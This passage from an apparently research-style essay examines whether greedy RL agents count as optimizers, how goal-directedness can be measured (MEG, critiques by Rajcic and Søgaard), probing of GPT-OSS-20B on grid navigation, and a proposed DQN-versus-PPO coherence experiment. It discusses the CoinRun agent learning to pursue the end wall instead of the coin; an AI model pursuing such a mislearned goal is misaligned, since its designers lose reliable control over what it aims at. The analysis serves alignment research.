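| Selection | Evaluating options and outputting the best | Yes, within each step | No, unless its network does so | Yes |
| Control | Steering one path towards a result | Depends on its values | Depends on its training | Yes, if it looks far enough ahead |
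| General search | Accepting new objectives | No | No | Yes |
| Intentional stance and MEG | How well an objective predicts behaviour | High if its values are coherent | High if its actions are coherent | High |

Whether the greedy agent counts as an optimizer depends more on the definition than it does for the other two. Under the accounts based on mechanism, it depends on whether a short handwritten loop is enough to count as optimization, and more experiments wouldn't change the answer. Under control and MEG, it depends on the learned values, so experiments can decide it for any particular agent.

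Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. If the greedy step counts as search, then search isn't sufficient, because an agent using the same argmax can pursue a goal steadily with one set of values and dither with another. The CoinRun actor suggests that search isn't necessary either, but this depends on the unchecked assumption that the actor's network doesn't search.

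### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Some of their objections to MEG concern edge cases, such as a grid with no cheese in it. Every strategy is then equally good at getting the cheese, so aimless wandering looks the same as an optimal search. MEG is zero here, but they reply that zero is also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally directed towards the cheese. That is true but seems harmless, since nobody would read a score of zero as evidence of a goal.

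Their objection about *granularity* is stronger. A mouse that always goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. These descriptions include different conditions, and the mouse's behaviour so far fits them all. The corridor agent might be heading for cell 7, for the rightmost cell, or for whatever ends the episode. Moving the coin in CoinRun ruled out one description of the agent's goal, but the agent's behaviour still fit "the end wall", "the far right" and "the place just before the wall" until Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. Further tests can rule out more descriptions, but never all of them.

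They also point out that MacDermott and colleagues model a single agent whose environment doesn't respond strategically. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Fixing a chess agent's opponent avoids this problem, but the resulting score applies only to games against that opponent.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. The corridor figures support this, since the agent with the isolated error scores 0.21 or 1.10 depending on the class of utility functions. But once the class is fixed, anyone who calculates the score will get the same result, so two researchers who agree that a goal should be a single bonus in one cell will also agree about which agent has one. The argument therefore rules out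 a measure that is free of assumptions, but not one that states them. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as heuristics, provided that researchers make the assumptions prominent.

They think looking inside the agent doesn't solve the problem, because different systems can implement the same goal in quite different ways, and part of the goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned, and it did no better than chance.

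This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks sorted points into classes and did not act toward a goal over time, and the classifier was given only their raw weights. Researchers have had more success studying a network's activations in particular situations, as in the Sokoban and chess studies. The point about multiple implementations still applies to greedy agents, since very different tables of values can lead to the same choices.

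Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic multi-agent simulations. They draw on a 2024 study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity that tracked the animals' progress through a task rather than the goal itself. Similarly, the values in the corridor rise with every step towards cell 7 without indicating that it is the goal.

### Combining behaviour with internal probes

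One response to these difficulties is to judge an agent's actions against its own representation of the world. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked the model to navigate to a goal square on grids ranging from 7×7 to 15×15. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

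The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. Useless objects distracted it. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether such a model has a second goal or is merely confused.

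Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. A nonlinear probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. It tended to place the agent and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls. The researchers computed the best moves on each reconstructed grid and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. They infer that many failures come from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

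Part of that figure may be due to chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid, so even a map with the goal in the wrong place would make some mistakes look right. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better on average than the reconstructed one, which suggests that the probe misses information the model uses. Editing the activity in a single layer at the probed positions didn't change the model's moves, and only edits across all layers had an effect, so it is unclear how far the decoded map guides the model's choices.

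Applying this method to a greedy agent would require a different comparison. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so comparing its actions with its Q-values is uninformative. The useful comparison is between its values and what the network represents about the situation, such as the coin's position. If a CoinRun critic's activity encoded that position accurately but its values didn't depend on it, we could conclude that the agent knew where the coin was and had learned to value something else. If the activity didn't encode the position, the agent's indifference to the coin would be a failure of perception. Langosco and colleagues tested only the critic's output, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

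### Comparing the preferences of DQN and PPO agents

During the 2019 exchange, the paper's author suggested comparing how coherent DQN and PPO agents' preferences are, based on their choices. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. It would test whether learning to predict return makes an agent's choices more coherent than learning the choices directly, which is the main empirical claim behind treating DQN differently.

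The experiment would have to compare choices across situations. Within a single state, each agent ranks the actions by a single list of numbers, so it cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle becomes possible when the options appear two at a time in different states. For example, if one maze has an apple and a pear, another has a pear and a plum, and a third has a plum and an apple, the network receives three different images and can rank the fruits inconsistently.

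There is some reason to expect DQN to do better. If each fruit has a fixed reward and the mazes are otherwise alike, accurate values can't produce a cycle, and neither can values with errors less than half the smallest difference in value. Q-learning's update equation also ties the values of successive states together, which is why the error that spread through the corridor was consistent. No such equation connects a policy network's scores in successive states. However, policy churn might leave a DQN agent with inconsistent preferences between fruits of similar value.

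A direct comparison of the two algorithms would be hard to interpret because they explore differently and so learn from different experience. PPO agents also normally choose at random among plausible actions, which can look like inconsistency. A cleaner test would train one network with both a policy output and an action-value output on the same data, then let each output choose in turn. Engines like Leela come close to this design, but the published comparisons measure playing strength. MEG could score each output's choices in familiar and new mazes, using a class of simple utility functions fixed in advance. If the value output were clearly more coherent in the new mazes, that would support the author's view that Q represents an objective in a way that a policy doesn't. If the two were equally coherent, that would support the researcher's advice to ignore the difference.
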